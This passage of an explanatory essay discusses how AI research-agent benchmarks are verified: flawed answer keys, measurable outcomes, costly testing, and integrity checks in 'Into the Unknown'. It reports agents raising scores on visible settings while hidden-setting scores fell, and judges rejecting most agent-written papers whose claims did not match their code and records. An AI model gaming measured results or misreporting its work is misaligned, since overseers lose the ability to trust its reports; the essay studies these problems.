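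Experts can recheck disputed answers, but this takes longer as the questions get harder, and they may repeat the original mistake. Nadgir and colleagues found many of CORE-Bench's errors only because strong agents kept failing tasks that they appeared to have done correctly. Good answer keys already take a lot of work to write. Building *PAPERBENCHX* took more than 1,000 hours of doctoral-level work, about ten hours per task. Those tasks used published results, whereas open problems have no known answer to put in a key.

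This argument is strong for questions that only an expert can grade, but much weaker when better results can be measured. A mediocre programmer can time a brilliant programmer's code and check that its output is correct. AIRS-Bench scores forecasts of ride-hailing data by comparing them with what happened, so its organisers don't need to know how to make the forecasts themselves. Tests like these can still measure a model's performance when it is far better than any human expert's.

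Not every numerical score leaves room above the experts. When people label the dataset, as they often do for language tasks, the score is only as good as their judgement. A model that interprets the sentences more accurately than the labellers did will lose marks wherever their labels are wrong.

Measurement can also be slow and expensive. One pass through MLS-Bench takes about 705 hours on a high-end GPU, or five hours per task, because the organisers have to train models with each new method. Even then, success with small models doesn't guarantee success with the largest ones. Agents can produce ideas much faster than anyone can test them properly, a problem Lyu and colleagues call "scalable discovery under unscalable verification".

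An agent may also improve the measured result without improving anything else. In another of Lyu and colleagues' experiments, two systems received scores from only two of a task's three settings while they searched for better methods. Their scores in those two settings held steady or rose, but their scores in the third, which was hidden from them, fell.

Some work without a measurable result can still be checked by people or models that couldn't have done it. The integrity rules in *Into the Unknown* mainly require a judge to compare a paper's claims with the agent's code and records. This takes patience more than exceptional ability, and it was enough to reject 114 of the 135 papers. Grading a paper took less than half an hour on average, while writing one took about 14 hours.

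Honest records don't make a paper important, so *Into the Unknown* judges importance by conditions that the scientists wrote before anyone had done the research. An agent that found something more valuable in a different direction would not meet those conditions. A scientist could read the paper and change them, but only if they recognised the discovery. A model that knew much more than the scientist might not be able to convince them.
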